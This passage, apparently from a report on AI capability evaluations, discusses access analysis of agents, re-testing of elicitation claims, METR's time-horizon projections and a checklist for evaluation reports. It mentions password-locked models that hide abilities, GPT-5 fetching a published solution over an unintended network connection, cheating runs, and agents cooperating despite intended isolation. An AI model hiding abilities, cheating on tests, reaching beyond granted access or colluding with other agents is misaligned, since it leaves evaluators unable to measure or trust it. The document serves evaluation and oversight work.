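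ACaM doesn't cover everything either. It reads only Python, and it can't inspect remote services or code that someone has disguised to defeat analysis. When it can't resolve part of a program, it generally reports "unknown", which is the safe answer. But if a program works out a file's name while running, ACaM treats the file as not secret by default, so it can miss a leak. Livshits and colleagues would call this a soundy analysis, and Santra and colleagues disclose the exception.

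A bigger limit for capability evaluation is that "capability" in ACaM means access. ACaM can establish that an agent can run any program, but not whether its model is skilled enough to write a dangerous one. For an agent with a terminal, the result may be too broad to help much.

An evaluator could still use this kind of analysis to compare the agent in the test with the agent in the product. Any file, network connection or program that only the product can reach is a modification the test left out. The analysis could also expose access that the evaluators hadn't meant to give, like the network connection GPT-5 used to fetch a published solution in NIST's tests. Santra and colleagues did not try either use, but the analysis averaged 57 seconds and $0.77 per agent, so it would be fast and cheap enough to run routinely.

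### Checking the result later

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. A second team can test that declaration, and a projection can be checked against later results.

Google's Naptime is the best-known case of a second team beating a published score. In a more recent case, *The Elicitation Game* had concluded that steering, or adjusting a model's activations, fails to recover hidden abilities. Le and colleagues tried their own form of steering on the password-locked models released from that study, using the same kind of multiple-choice questions. It recovered 99% of the hidden performance from one model, 94% from another and 44% from a third. The original result was correct for the steering methods tested but not for steering in general.

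Le and colleagues could check this because the models were public. For a closed model, a second team needs access from the developer and enough time to use it. If the second team succeeds, its result still needs careful interpretation, because it may have used a technique that didn't exist at the time of the first test. In that case, the first team's work was sound, but its margin may have been too small. The second team can check for this by starting with methods that were available on the original date and adding newer ones afterwards.

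METR doesn't expect the first team to anticipate everything. It notes that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week. The declaration covers only known approaches that would predictably help a lot, so a second team could beat the score without showing that the declaration was false.

#### A projection that can be checked

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months. It resampled its data many times, and each time estimated the model's time horizon and the rate at which OpenAI's models had been improving. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similar models internally before the release. METR took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting projections as its worst case, a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

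OpenAI's later models stayed below that limit under METR's usual scoring. gentic.news, a second-hand source, puts GPT-5.4 at about 5.7 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated two months after the projected period ended, reached 11.3 hours, but that figure counts cheating as failure. Under the other scoring method, Sol went far past the limit, so the projection held only if METR is right to count cheating as failure.

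The projection also covered only one company. According to gentic.news, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours, just under a limit that METR had described as a worst case. A government that had applied the projection to the whole industry would have had a much smaller margin than it appeared to have.

Forecasts of the most likely outcome can fail sooner. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits predictions for 2026 that a researcher now at METR made on 14 January, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Within about a month, her predictions about software engineering seemed "much too conservative" to her.

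These checks all compare one test result with another, and none compares a projection with what users achieved. METR treats its benchmark figures as rough upper bounds because it thinks agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks. This may well be true on average, but a determined attacker who picks suitable targets might get better results than the average user.

Someone also has to make the later measurements, and METR warns on its page of new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure some models late or not at all. People can also discover an omission by accident, as in a July 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents cooperated even though the company had meant to isolate them from one another.

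### A checklist for reading an evaluation report

A reader can ask the following questions about any report concluding that a model is below a threshold. If the report leaves one unanswered, the conclusion may still be true, but it depends on an assumption about the answer.

1. For tools, scaffolding, retrieval, fine-tuning and compute, did the evaluators test the change, give a reason why nobody could make it, or cover it with a margin? Did they test any changes together?
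2. Did someone read the failed runs, and does the report say how many failures had an easy fix? Did exclusions or reruns lower the score?
3. Did someone read the successful runs for cheating and leaked answers? Would the verdict change if doubtful runs counted the other way?
4. Have the evaluators shown that their methods can recover an ability hidden in a model, on tasks like the ones behind the verdict?
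5. What could the agent's tools actually reach during the test, judging by their code and settings, and can the released product reach anything more?
6. Has an independent team tried to beat the score, and how much time and access did it have?
7. Does the report make a dated prediction that a later result could contradict, and how did the evaluators' previous predictions turn out?
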